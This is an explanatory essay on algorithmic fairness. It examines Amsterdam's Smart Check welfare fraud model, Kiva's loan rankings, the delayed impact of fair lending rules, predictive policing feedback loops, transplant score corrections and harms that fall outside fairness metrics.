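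The attention an item receives depends on more than its position. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) discusses evidence that visually striking items draw more attention than their place in the list would predict. Two applicants could therefore have equal exposure when it is calculated from position, while one gets most of the clicks because of a much better photograph. Prejudiced employers could also look at every applicant and still interview only men.

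There is little evidence about what happens after someone clicks on a result or an advert. LinkedIn's experiment tracked outcomes only as far as messages, and the Facebook studies measured who saw the adverts and how much the adverts cost. None of them recorded whether people got an interview, a job or a home.

Kiva, the nonprofit whose staff helped develop measures of fairness, has a version of this problem. Its website ranks loan requests, and members of the public choose which to fund, usually $25 at a time. Every request gets the same number of days, regardless of size. Suppose two borrowers ask for $500 and $2,000, and Kiva shows each request to 1,000 lenders, of whom 2% contribute $25. Each borrower raises $500, which covers the whole of the first loan but only a quarter of the second, even though both requests had the same exposure.

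In Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues' workshops, one employee suggested rotating requests through the best positions, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. Another wanted to consider how much time a request had left. But staff were unsure what result to aim for. One asked whether it would even be fair for all requests posted on the same day to reach their target at the same speed.

Staff also had several concerns unrelated to shares. They wanted the site to respect borrowers' dignity, but knew that a large, clear picture of a smiling face would probably attract more money, which is unfair to borrowers without one. They worried about "playing God" by deciding for lenders which causes deserved support. Some feared that personal recommendations would keep lenders in an "echo chamber" of familiar countries and trades.

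Those recommendations favour some requests over others, but they may still help borrowers as a whole, because lenders who see requests they like are more likely to return and lend again. When workshop participants chose indicators of fairness, the most popular were how many lenders became regular users and how often requests that were about to expire, or were nearly funded, reached their target. Kiva could improve either measure without making exposure more equal.

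## What happened when Amsterdam tried to build a fair fraud check?

Unlike Meta, which built its system to settle a lawsuit, Amsterdam tried to build a fair algorithm voluntarily. Between 2019 and 2023 the city developed Smart Check, which picked out welfare applications that needed a closer look. The city tested it for bias, tried to correct the bias it found and let journalists examine the results, so the project is a rare chance to see how fairness methods work for a willing provider.

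Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. In an earlier scandal, the national government used an algorithm to produce risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### The design of Smart Check

Normally, an Amsterdam caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by three news organisations.

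Smart Check was to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them justified. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since anyone who receives too much in benefits has to pay it back. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

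The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that mostly adds up separate contributions from each feature, so that staff could see what raised a score.

Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56, but a flag did not lead to automatic rejection. One employee checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third made the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, which lists government algorithms.

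The training data were less carefully designed. They came from 3,400 past investigations, so they mostly described people someone had already found suspicious. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. The city also admitted that staff could interpret the label in different ways. If they had applied it more readily to foreigners, the model would have learned to do the same.

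### Four measures of the first model

In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked on the joint report, gives the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group that fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
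| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

The base rates can also be calculated from these figures. The last two rows give the same wrong flags as a share of all applicants and as a share of applicants who needed no investigation. Dividing the first share by the second gives the proportion of applicants who needed no investigation, which is 13.70/25.86, or 53%, for Dutch applicants and 17.68/43.88, or 40%, for non-Dutch applicants. The base rates, meaning the proportions who did need investigation, are therefore about 47% and 60%. The results per 1,000 applicants were roughly as follows.

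| Outcome per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, needed investigation | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, did not need it | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, needed investigation | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, did not need it | 393 | 226 |

A non-Dutch applicant whose paperwork was in order had a 44% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position. Someone could still defend the model because its flags were more reliable for non-Dutch applicants, 60% of whom needed investigation. But that defence depends on the labels being right. If staff were too quick to label non-Dutch applicants' applications as investigation worthy, some of the 354 flags counted as correct were mistakes.

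The city chose the third measure, the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. An unjustified investigation can be stressful or even traumatic, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the second measure because it thought the reliability of flags had more to do with efficiency than with harm to vulnerable groups.

This choice is reasonable, but oddly it allows a higher false positive rate (the share of people needing no investigation who are flagged anyway) in a group where fewer people need no investigation. If Smart Check had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, it would have met the city's criterion exactly. Yet its false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants, against 26% for Dutch ones. The choice of measure would matter much less among ordinary applicants, because most of their applications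 are sound and the two measures are nearly equal.

The city's measure is also easier to calculate, because staff need to check only the flagged applications. A false positive rate depends on the unflagged ones too, which nobody normally investigates.

### Correcting the first model

In May 2022, the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

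The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias to the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The team then reweighted the training data. Investigation-worthy cases counted for more if the applicant had a Western nationality and for less otherwise, and the reverse held for cases that had needed no investigation. The formula was the same one used to reweight the invented lender's past borrowers. If the groups had been Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, equal in size and with the base rates above, an investigation-worthy case would have counted as about 1.13 cases for a Dutch applicant and 0.89 for a non-Dutch one.

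After the correction, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in the reliability of flags grew. One likely reason is that when a model has to flag more people from the group with fewer problems, it usually has to include weaker cases. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also grew, but the city did not know this at the time because its bias tests had not covered parenthood. The team did not try to correct the difference between men and women.

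A more accurate model can reduce several gaps at once, so Lighthouse is slightly too strong in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. But reweighting gave the model no new information about applicants, so it could not produce that kind of improvement.

Reweighting is also a blunt way to fix error rates. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, point out that it pushes a model towards demographic parity, whichever gap the developer wants to close. In their tests on 3,000 simulated datasets with accurate labels, where a small group had the higher base rate, reweighting made the model miss an extra 6% of that group's true cases, or about 82 in every 10,000 members. These extra misses accounted for roughly three-quarters of the apparent improvement in fairness. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not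 have noticed them.

Their main concern is medicine, where a missed case can leave a patient untreated. In a fraud check, a missed case spares somebody an investigation, at least until the city discovers the overpayment. The more obvious harm in Amsterdam would be to Western applicants with sound applications, who could be wrongly flagged more often after the correction.

### The 2023 pilot

The city next piloted Smart Check on real applicants, and the model scored nearly 1,600 applications. The pilot probably began in April 2023, the month both official sources give, and was over by the end of August. The Algorithm Register dates it from April to July, and Openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform that carries the city's own account, dates it from April to August. Lighthouse gives June to August.

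Lighthouse found that the biases had mostly reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its flags were about as likely to uncover a real problem as caseworkers' flags.

Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. It is hard to tell which account is right about performance, because sources disagree about how the pilot was run. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would have left no caseworker decisions on the same applications to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center's report, however, describes a human reviewing each application in parallel.

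Neither account gave the city the confidence it needed that the model did not discriminate. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about one more year to test and improve it. But in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April.

### Why did the bias reverse?

The model's high number of flags is easier to explain than the reversal. Lighthouse suggests that the threshold was too low because problem cases were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. Suppose half the training cases were investigation-worthy but only 7% of real applications were, and nothing else differed. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1, in the training data. Multiplying by the real odds of 0.07/0.93 gives about 0.096 to 1, a probability of about 9%. To flag only people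 with at least a 56% chance of a real problem, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse doubts that the threshold explains the reversal. It may have contributed, since changing a threshold can affect the share of people flagged more in one group than in another. But a low threshold isn't inherently more likely to hurt women and Dutch nationals than other groups.

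The correction may have gone too far. The team had set the weights to offset a difference between nationalities in old investigations. If that difference was smaller among the people who applied in 2023, the same weights would have shifted too many flags to Western applicants. This could explain the results for nationality but not for sex, because the team had not reweighted by sex.

A change in the applicants could explain both reversals. So could a change in how staff judged the flagged applications, because the count of wrong flags depends on their opinion. The pilot wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals, and the city had found the same pattern among its caseworkers. The match may be a coincidence, and the experts who checked the first model's flags had found the opposite pattern.

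Chance could also plausibly explain the gap. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men and 17.1% of the women, a ratio of 1.22. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would be about −0.5 to 6.6 percentage points, which includes zero. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the interval would be about 0.3 to 8.5 points, which only just excludes zero. A relative difference of 22% in a pilot of this size is therefore weak evidence of bias, and the city seems right to call the result inconclusive.

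The available data cannot settle the question. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran Lighthouse's tests themselves and returned totals for each group. They could not reproduce the original split between training and test data, and their new figures for the reweighted model did not quite match those in the city's earlier bias report. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

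The totals covered one characteristic at a time, such as sex or nationality. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave a model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Nobody can check this from separate totals for each characteristic. Even with complete records, a pilot of 1,600 people would include few people from such narrow groups.

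### Rotterdam, France and the return to caseworkers

Other welfare agencies used similar systems with much less scrutiny. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 benefit recipients with a model that had 315 inputs, including age, gender, fluency in Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. Lighthouse Reports found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents and young people, among others. By the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection.

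Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether some groups were overrepresented among the people with the highest scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. However, the city also said it had suspended the model after similar internal assessments found bias that it could not remove. France's social security agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

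Amsterdam's tests exposed the first model's bias before it affected anyone, and they gave officials a reason to end the pilot after a few months. Rotterdam, by contrast, used its model for about four years.

But unequal treatment continued after the pilot ended, because Amsterdam went back to the caseworkers its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that returning to them was also a decision with biased results. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

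### What people on benefits thought

The city had also consulted the Participation Council, a panel of up to 15 benefit recipients and interest group representatives. City staff presented the plan in late 2021. In March 2022, two months before the first bias test, the panel advised them to stop.

Some of the panel's objections concerned the design. It thought treating age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory, so the team removed age and several other variables. Other objections applied to any version of the system, so changing the weights could not answer them. The panel said that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to using algorithms on citizens without democratic control. The city went ahead despite these objections.

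De Koning thought the panel would never have accepted Smart Check, because its members feared another scandal. That may be true, but Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the reporters that the panel had always considered the caseworkers' existing process discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on different problems, such as benefits that had not kept up with the cost of living. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

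In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Dutch human rights institute, Weerts (2026) argues that metrics and technical corrections are never enough to detect or prevent discrimination. The risk also depends on what happens to the people an algorithm selects and whether they can get a wrong decision reversed, neither of which Amsterdam could have learned from equal shares of wrong flags.

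Larger surveys suggest that the panel's distrust was not unusual. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain for *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*. In the first American survey, participants imagined a choice between a public servant who would take eight weeks to decide on a claim and an AI program that would be one to six weeks faster but wrongly reject 5% to 30% more claims. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

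On average, Americans accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and in a similar survey the British accepted 5. But claimants' ratings were about 6 points lower than non-claimants' in both countries. Non-claimants who tried to predict claimants' answers overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the American survey and 4.2 in the British one, even though the British participants could earn money for accurate predictions. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits in the past, did not noticeably improve these predictions.

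Some British participants also learned that claimants could appeal to a human. This made no statistically significant difference to their preferences, although the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), a press release about the study, describes a slight increase in trust.

A difference of 6 points on a 100-point scale is modest, and the surveys described a different kind of system, an AI that decides claims faster but makes more mistakes, whereas Smart Check was supposed to make fewer mistakes and left the decision to staff. But even when the AI in the British survey was as fast and accurate as a public servant, people slightly preferred the public servant, with an average rating of 45.

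## Does meeting a fairness criterion leave people better off?

A fairness criterion compares groups at one moment, but the decisions it covers have later effects. A loan can pay for a training course or leave someone in debt, and either result changes the score a lender sees next time. Decisions also affect what data a system collects, and people may behave differently once they know the rule. A rule that meets the criterion when an auditor checks it can therefore leave a group worse off later.

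### Loans that raise or lower a credit score

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) model one round of lending. Borrowers who repay gain points on their credit score, borrowers who default lose points, and the scores of refused applicants stay the same. They use the model to calculate how each group's average score changes under different lending rules.

In their experiments, repaying adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150. Someone who would repay with probability p can therefore expect a change of

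75p − 150(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above two thirds. At the invented lender, a high scorer who gets a loan gains 30 points on average and a low scorer loses 105.

The original version of the lender gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 0.5 on a default. It can meet either of the criteria below most cheaply by lending more to group B.

| Rule | High scorers approved in B | Low scorers approved in B | Average change across all 100 people in B |
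|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | +6 |
| Demographic parity | 20 | 30 | −25.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 | 48 | −44.4 |

Group A's average rises by 15 points in all three cases. Equal opportunity harms group B most because half of B's reliable applicants have the low score. To approve 80% of reliable applicants in B, as in A, the lender has to accept 48 low scorers, about 38 of whom would default.

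A smaller increase in lending would do less harm. If the lender approved five low scorers in B, the group's average would still rise slightly, though by less than with no extra loans; a sixth approval would make it fall.

### What the result depends on

The outcome depends most on how many points a borrower loses by defaulting. Under demographic parity, B's average score would rise if that loss were less than about 59 points, but the 30 extra borrowers would gain on average only if it were less than about 19.

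The scores might also be wrong. If the low scorers in B really had a 70% chance of repaying, each would gain 7.5 points on average from a loan, and parity would raise B's average by 8.25 points instead of 6. Liu and colleagues show more generally that fairness criteria are more likely to help when a bank underestimates the disadvantaged group. A small underestimate would not be enough here, because the low scorers gain on average only if their true chance of repaying is above two thirds.

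The size of the groups can matter too. If a default costs the lender 2, the lender meets parity by refusing people in A, and B's average still rises by 6 points. If A had 400 applicants instead of 100, refusing enough of them to reach parity would cost the lender 48 in profit, while making 30 extra loans to B would cost 42. The lender would make the extra loans, and B's average would fall by 25.5 points. A small minority is therefore at greater risk of getting loans it cannot repay.

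Liu and colleagues also assume that banks are stricter than borrowers need them to be, since a bank can lose the whole loan but gains only the interest. Under this assumption, lending purely for profit never lowers a group's average score. The original version of the invented lender does not meet this assumption, because its cut-off is one third. If anyone had a score of 0.5, the lender would make money by approving them, but they would lose 37.5 points on average.

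A credit score is also an incomplete measure of how someone is doing. In the model, being refused a loan does no harm. That may be roughly true of the person's credit score, but a refusal does harm someone who needed the money to repair the car they drive to work.

### Results on American credit data

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. They used real data on who fell behind with their debts but assumed the score changes of +75 and −150.

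When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it gained on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, but equal opportunity and lending purely for profit did not. When the bank lost ten times as much, neither fairness criterion lowered the average.

The cut-offs help explain the difference. A bank that loses four times its gain approves people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and one that loses ten times its gain requires at least 91%. Borrowers benefit on average when that chance is at least 67%. The stricter bank refuses more people who would benefit from a loan, so a fairness rule can do more good there before it starts to do harm.

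Equal opportunity did better than parity in these data but worse in the example of the invented lender. Liu and colleagues found that neither criterion is always safer. Equal opportunity can even reduce the number of loans to the disadvantaged group if the bank already approves a larger share of that group's reliable applicants than of the other group's.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could maximise the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting how much profit it loses. This would avoid loans that are likely to hurt the borrower, but the bank would need to predict accurately how loans affect people. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) also favours aiming at outcomes. Only one of the combinations of method and objective it simulated was equitable between groups, within groups and over time, and that one pursued equality of outcome. The paper says this refutes the delayed impact of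 fairness. That seems too strong, because Liu and colleagues showed that two particular criteria can do harm, not that every fairness objective does.

### When borrowers apply again

An extra loan that loses money at first can lead to a profit later. Suppose a lender gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. Lending to an applicant with a 78% chance costs it 0.1 on average. But if repaying raises the applicant's chance to 85%, the lender gains 0.25 on average from the next loan. If the applicant defaults, the lender refuses the next application and loses nothing more. On average, the lender gains about 0.1 over both rounds, and the applicant's credit score rises by about 25 points after the first loan.

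Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, found a similar effect when they simulated 500,000 applicants from the same credit data. Their simulated bank lost five times as much on a default as it gained on a repaid loan. The bank could do better in the second round and refuse fewer Black applicants by lowering their cut-off from about 655 points to 580, without changing the cut-off for white applicants. The comparison leaves out what the extra loans cost the bank in the first round. Refusing fewer applicants also does not necessarily raise their scores.

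The benefit depended on the type of rule. This rule aimed to reduce refusals in the worse-off group. A rule that aimed to equalise refusals also made the bank turn away more white applicants, who made up 88% of the data. Under that rule, the bank did best by ignoring fairness.

Valdrighi and colleagues also describe how accuracy can mislead lenders that judge themselves by it. In one simulation, scores could only fall, and only after a default. As the bank made more risky loans to Black applicants, more of them defaulted and became less likely to repay in future. The bank's accuracy then improved because it could correctly refuse these applicants, who were now worse off.

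### Patrols that create their own evidence

A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, and police discover little crime in places they don't patrol. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen. Police then patrol those places, and the crime they find there becomes part of the data for the next forecast.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, show how this can go wrong. Imagine one officer, two districts called North and South, and an urn with a coloured ball for every recorded crime. Each day has two steps:

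1. The officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour.
2. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in North and 11% of the time in South. If South has a share s of the balls, the chance that the next new ball belongs to South is

0.11s / (0.11s + 0.10(1 − s)).

This is greater than s whenever both colours are in the urn, so South's share tends to grow. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer eventually goes only to South, even though South has only slightly more crime. If the two rates are equal, the final split is random and depends on the initial records, so police never learn that the rates are equal. An auditor who compared forecasts with records might find nothing wrong, because nearly all the new records would come from the district the software had picked.

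The proposed correction is to discard more records from the places police visit most. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in North and 100 in South, and finds 90 crimes in North and 11 in South. Discarding 90% of North's records and 10% of South's leaves 9 records from North and 9.9 from South, which matches the true ratio of 10 to 11.

Ensign and colleagues tested this with data from Oakland, California. They modelled two districts, the one with the most recorded drug crime and one chosen at random. Based on estimated drug use, the first should have received 61% of patrols, but the urn model sent all of them there. With the correction, the model settled near that share. Adding crimes reported by residents weakened the feedback loop but did not remove it. The correction also worked in simulations of PredPol, a commercial forecasting system, though its forecasts remained noisy.

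The correction depends on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more readily in one district, the remaining records will still exaggerate crime there. The correction also treats patrolling in proportion to crime as the right goal, though residents may disagree about whether more patrols help them.

The evidence from real cities is less direct. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports that police following the algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although drug use was roughly equal across racial groups. The company replied that it did not forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies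 racially biased policing, study shows*.

The Markup (2021) later analysed PredPol's actual forecasts and found that the software was more likely to predict crime in areas with fewer white residents. This pattern is consistent with a feedback loop but does not prove one, because crime rates may also differ between areas. By then, Los Angeles had stopped using PredPol, and Santa Cruz and Oakland had banned predictive policing, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

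### When people respond to the rule

A rule can also change base rates by changing people's incentives. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) studies people who decide how to behave after learning how an algorithm will treat them.

Suppose a loan from the invented lender is worth $1,000 to any applicant, and people can become reliable by spending money, for example to pay off an old debt. In group A, becoming reliable raises the chance of a loan from 20% to 80%, which is worth $600. In group B, it raises the chance from 5.9% to 50%, which is worth $441. Someone who would have to spend $500 to become reliable would do it in group A but not in group B. If many people make this calculation, fewer people in group B become reliable, and the lender's low opinion of the group seems justified.

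Equalised odds, which requires equal error rates across groups, gives both groups the same incentive. Patty and Penn prove that, for yes-or-no decisions, equal error rates are necessary and sufficient to ensure that nobody would prefer, before the decision is made, to be in the other group. This holds if people in both groups value the results in the same way. It can fail when there are more than two possible decisions, for example if a lender can also offer a smaller loan.

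However, equal incentives may still be weak. If the lender meets equalised odds with its two lotteries, becoming reliable raises the chance of a loan from about 14% to 54% in both groups. That increase is worth about $400, so the person who would have to spend $500 to become reliable would not do so in either group.

Patty and Penn also discuss a model by Jung and colleagues (2020) in which an authority wants only to minimise crime. The authority's best rule will typically have equal error rates across groups, so fairness and the authority's goal can coincide. Hiding group membership has less predictable effects. In Patty and Penn's model of hiring, it can help both applicants and the employer, hurt both, or help one and hurt the other.

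Penn and Patty's 2026 model develops the same idea by adjusting the stakes until both groups comply equally. Valdrighi and colleagues cite another result by Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in which the usual conflict between criteria disappears once decisions affect people's behaviour. These models assume that people understand the rule, but few borrowers know a lender's error rates.

### Evidence from transplant patients

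Most of these findings come from models and simulations. *FairSense* (2025), a tool for simulating long-term fairness, compares its results with other analyses instead of real outcomes. Some field studies also don't show whether people ended up better off. LinkedIn's experiment counted messages but not jobs, and Amsterdam's pilot ended without a clear answer even about bias.

Two American studies from 2026 tracked what happened to patients waiting for transplants. This evidence is thin, since both studies examine corrections to medical scores rather than criteria such as equalised odds, and they show little about lending, hiring or welfare.

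The more encouraging study concerns kidney transplants. From 1999, a widely used formula made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, so many of these patients joined the transplant list late. In January 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national system, told hospitals to find those affected and restore their lost waiting time by January 2024 (OPTN, 2025).

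More than 21,000 Black candidates were credited with extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings soon after the change, then levelled off. The rate for other patients did not change significantly. But kidney transplants increased overall during the study, which may have hidden a small loss to people who moved down the list.

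Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any extra waiting time. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 104 of the 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital did not have the necessary laboratory records. Patients who had received little care before their kidneys failed may therefore have been the least able to prove how much they had lost.

The study measured transplants, and Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* notes that longer-term outcomes still need research. A separate OPTN report (2024) on the switch to a race-neutral formula found that deaths on the waiting list fell among Black candidates, but also in every other group, so the new formula may not be the reason.

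The liver study was less encouraging. Women on the American waiting list are more likely to die than men, partly because the old score overestimated how well their kidneys worked. In July 2023, the transplant system adopted MELD 3.0, which adds 1.33 points to every woman's score. A simulation had predicted 7,788 waiting-list deaths under the new score and 7,850 under the old one.

*Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) compared patients who joined the waiting list before and after the change.

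| Estimated chance of surviving 180 days | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 92.9% | 92.3% |
| Men | 93.9% | 92.8% |

The comparison showed no significant improvement in the survival gap between men and women. The gap shrank from about 1 percentage point to half a point, but only because survival fell more for men than for women. Someone who tracked only the gap might have called this progress. The comparison cannot show whether MELD 3.0 caused either decline, or whether more women would have died without it. Di Napoli and colleagues suggest that part of the problem lies outside the score, because the average donor liver is too large for many women.

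## Which harms do fairness metrics leave out?

On the American liver waiting list, the gap between men and women shrank while survival fell for both. Most fairness metrics compare groups of a system's own users, so they can miss a harm that falls on every group equally. They also usually leave out people who never use the system. Kulynych and colleagues argue that both omissions arise because fairness research mostly describes how a machine should behave and pays too little attention to what should happen in the world around it.

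### Specifications and requirements

The distinction comes from the software engineer Michael Jackson. Engineers install a machine to change some part of the world. In Jackson's terms, the requirements describe the change they want, and the domain assumptions describe how that part of the world already works. The specification covers only the machine's inputs and outputs. A machine can meet its specification and still fail the requirements if the assumptions are wrong.

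The invented lender might specify equal approval rates because it wants loans to benefit people in both groups. This assumes that a loan helps whoever gets it. In the credit-score example, that assumption was false, and meeting the specification exactly made group B worse off.

Kulynych and colleagues imagine police software that divides officers fairly between neighbourhoods. If each encounter with the police is riskier for minorities, a fair division of patrols still does them more harm. Kulynych and colleagues also use the real example of Uber, where passengers rate their drivers and drivers with poor ratings can lose access to the app. Even if Uber treated all drivers with the same rating identically, minority drivers could still be disadvantaged, because research they cite found that the ratings were biased against those drivers.

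This criticism applies less to the research on delayed impact, which models how a loan affects the borrower. But even that research generally leaves out everyone else the loan affects.

### A formula for the shortfall

Kulynych and colleagues also express the argument mathematically. As before, θ stands for the provider's settings and U for its own gain. B(θ) is the true benefit to people and their surroundings, and B̂(θ) is the provider's estimate of that benefit. Their idealised provider tries to maximise both U and B̂. Of all the settings on the Pareto frontier, it picks the one with the highest B̂, called θ\*. If it had known the true benefit, it would have picked θ° instead. The externality is

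ΔB = B(θ\*) − B(θ°).

A negative number means that people are worse off than they would have been if the provider had understood its effects on them.

Suppose a navigation app can send x hundred cars an hour through a town. The benefit to drivers is 12x − x², since each extra car adds to the congestion. Every hundred cars also harms the residents by k, in the same units. The provider counts only the benefit to drivers, so it sends 600 cars an hour, which maximises 12x − x². The net benefit, including the harm to residents, is 12x − x² − kx, which is highest with fewer cars.

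| Cost to residents (k) | Best number of cars | True benefit at the best number | True benefit at 600 cars | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 25 | 24 | 1 |
| 4 | 400 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 8 | 200 | 4 | −12 | 16 |

Kulynych and colleagues show that the shortfall grows roughly with the square of the omitted cost for a class of strictly concave functions, which have a single peak and get steeper further from it on both sides. Doubling the omitted cost therefore roughly quadruples the shortfall. The result is an approximation for small omitted costs, and it assumes that the provider's choice is already close to the peak of B̂.

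They present this as a warning about how fast harm can grow, but it is also mildly reassuring. A curve is almost flat near its peak, so a provider that leaves out something minor does little harm.

The idealised provider will give up any amount of its own gain to reach the peak of B̂. Kulynych and colleagues expect larger shortfalls from real companies, which may profit from leaving others to bear the harm. They also doubt that even a willing Waze could afford to account for every street's peculiarities or for how its routes interact with those of other apps.

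### Traffic in other people's streets

Kulynych and colleagues modelled the streets of Leonia, a New Jersey town beside a bridge into New York, as a network of 251 junctions and 661 road segments to see when an app would send drivers through the town. Crossing Leonia takes about four minutes, so an app that picks only the fastest route starts using the town once the same stretch of highway takes longer than four minutes. This happens when highway traffic slows to about 31 miles an hour. In Lieusaint, a larger French town, crossing takes seven minutes and the switch comes at about 16 miles an hour. These figures come from maps and estimated travel times, so they show when drivers have a reason to leave the highway but not how many do.

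Kulynych and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Cabannes and colleagues as evidence that heavy use of such apps can also harm drivers, by worsening congestion for all of them. Braess's paradox, a textbook example, shows how this is possible. Suppose 4,000 drivers can take either of two routes to a bridge. Each route has a wide stretch that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow stretch that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so everyone's journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

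Then an app finds a residential street that connects the two narrow stretches and takes almost no time to drive. The first driver to use both narrow stretches finishes the journey in about 40 minutes. But when all 4,000 do it, each narrow stretch takes 40 minutes and the journey takes 80. Nobody gains by switching back, because either of the old routes would now take 85. Comparing journey times between groups of users would show no gap, although everyone's journey takes 15 minutes longer than before and the residential street has 4,000 extra cars.

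An auditor could try to include residents by treating each town as a group and comparing the traffic on their streets. This would show that Leonia bears more than its neighbours. But if Leonia had 600 extra cars an hour and the next town had none, the provider could close the gap by sending 600 through each.

Fairness metrics for housing platforms can also miss harm to people who don't use the platform. Airbnb hosts could accept guests of every race at equal rates while short-term lets pushed up rents for people living nearby.

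### Low pay for every group

A company can also treat its users equally but badly. Overdorf and colleagues imagine Uber matching drivers with riders so fairly that drivers in every protected group earn similar wages. If Uber also holds those wages down to increase its profit, drivers in every group lose income equally.

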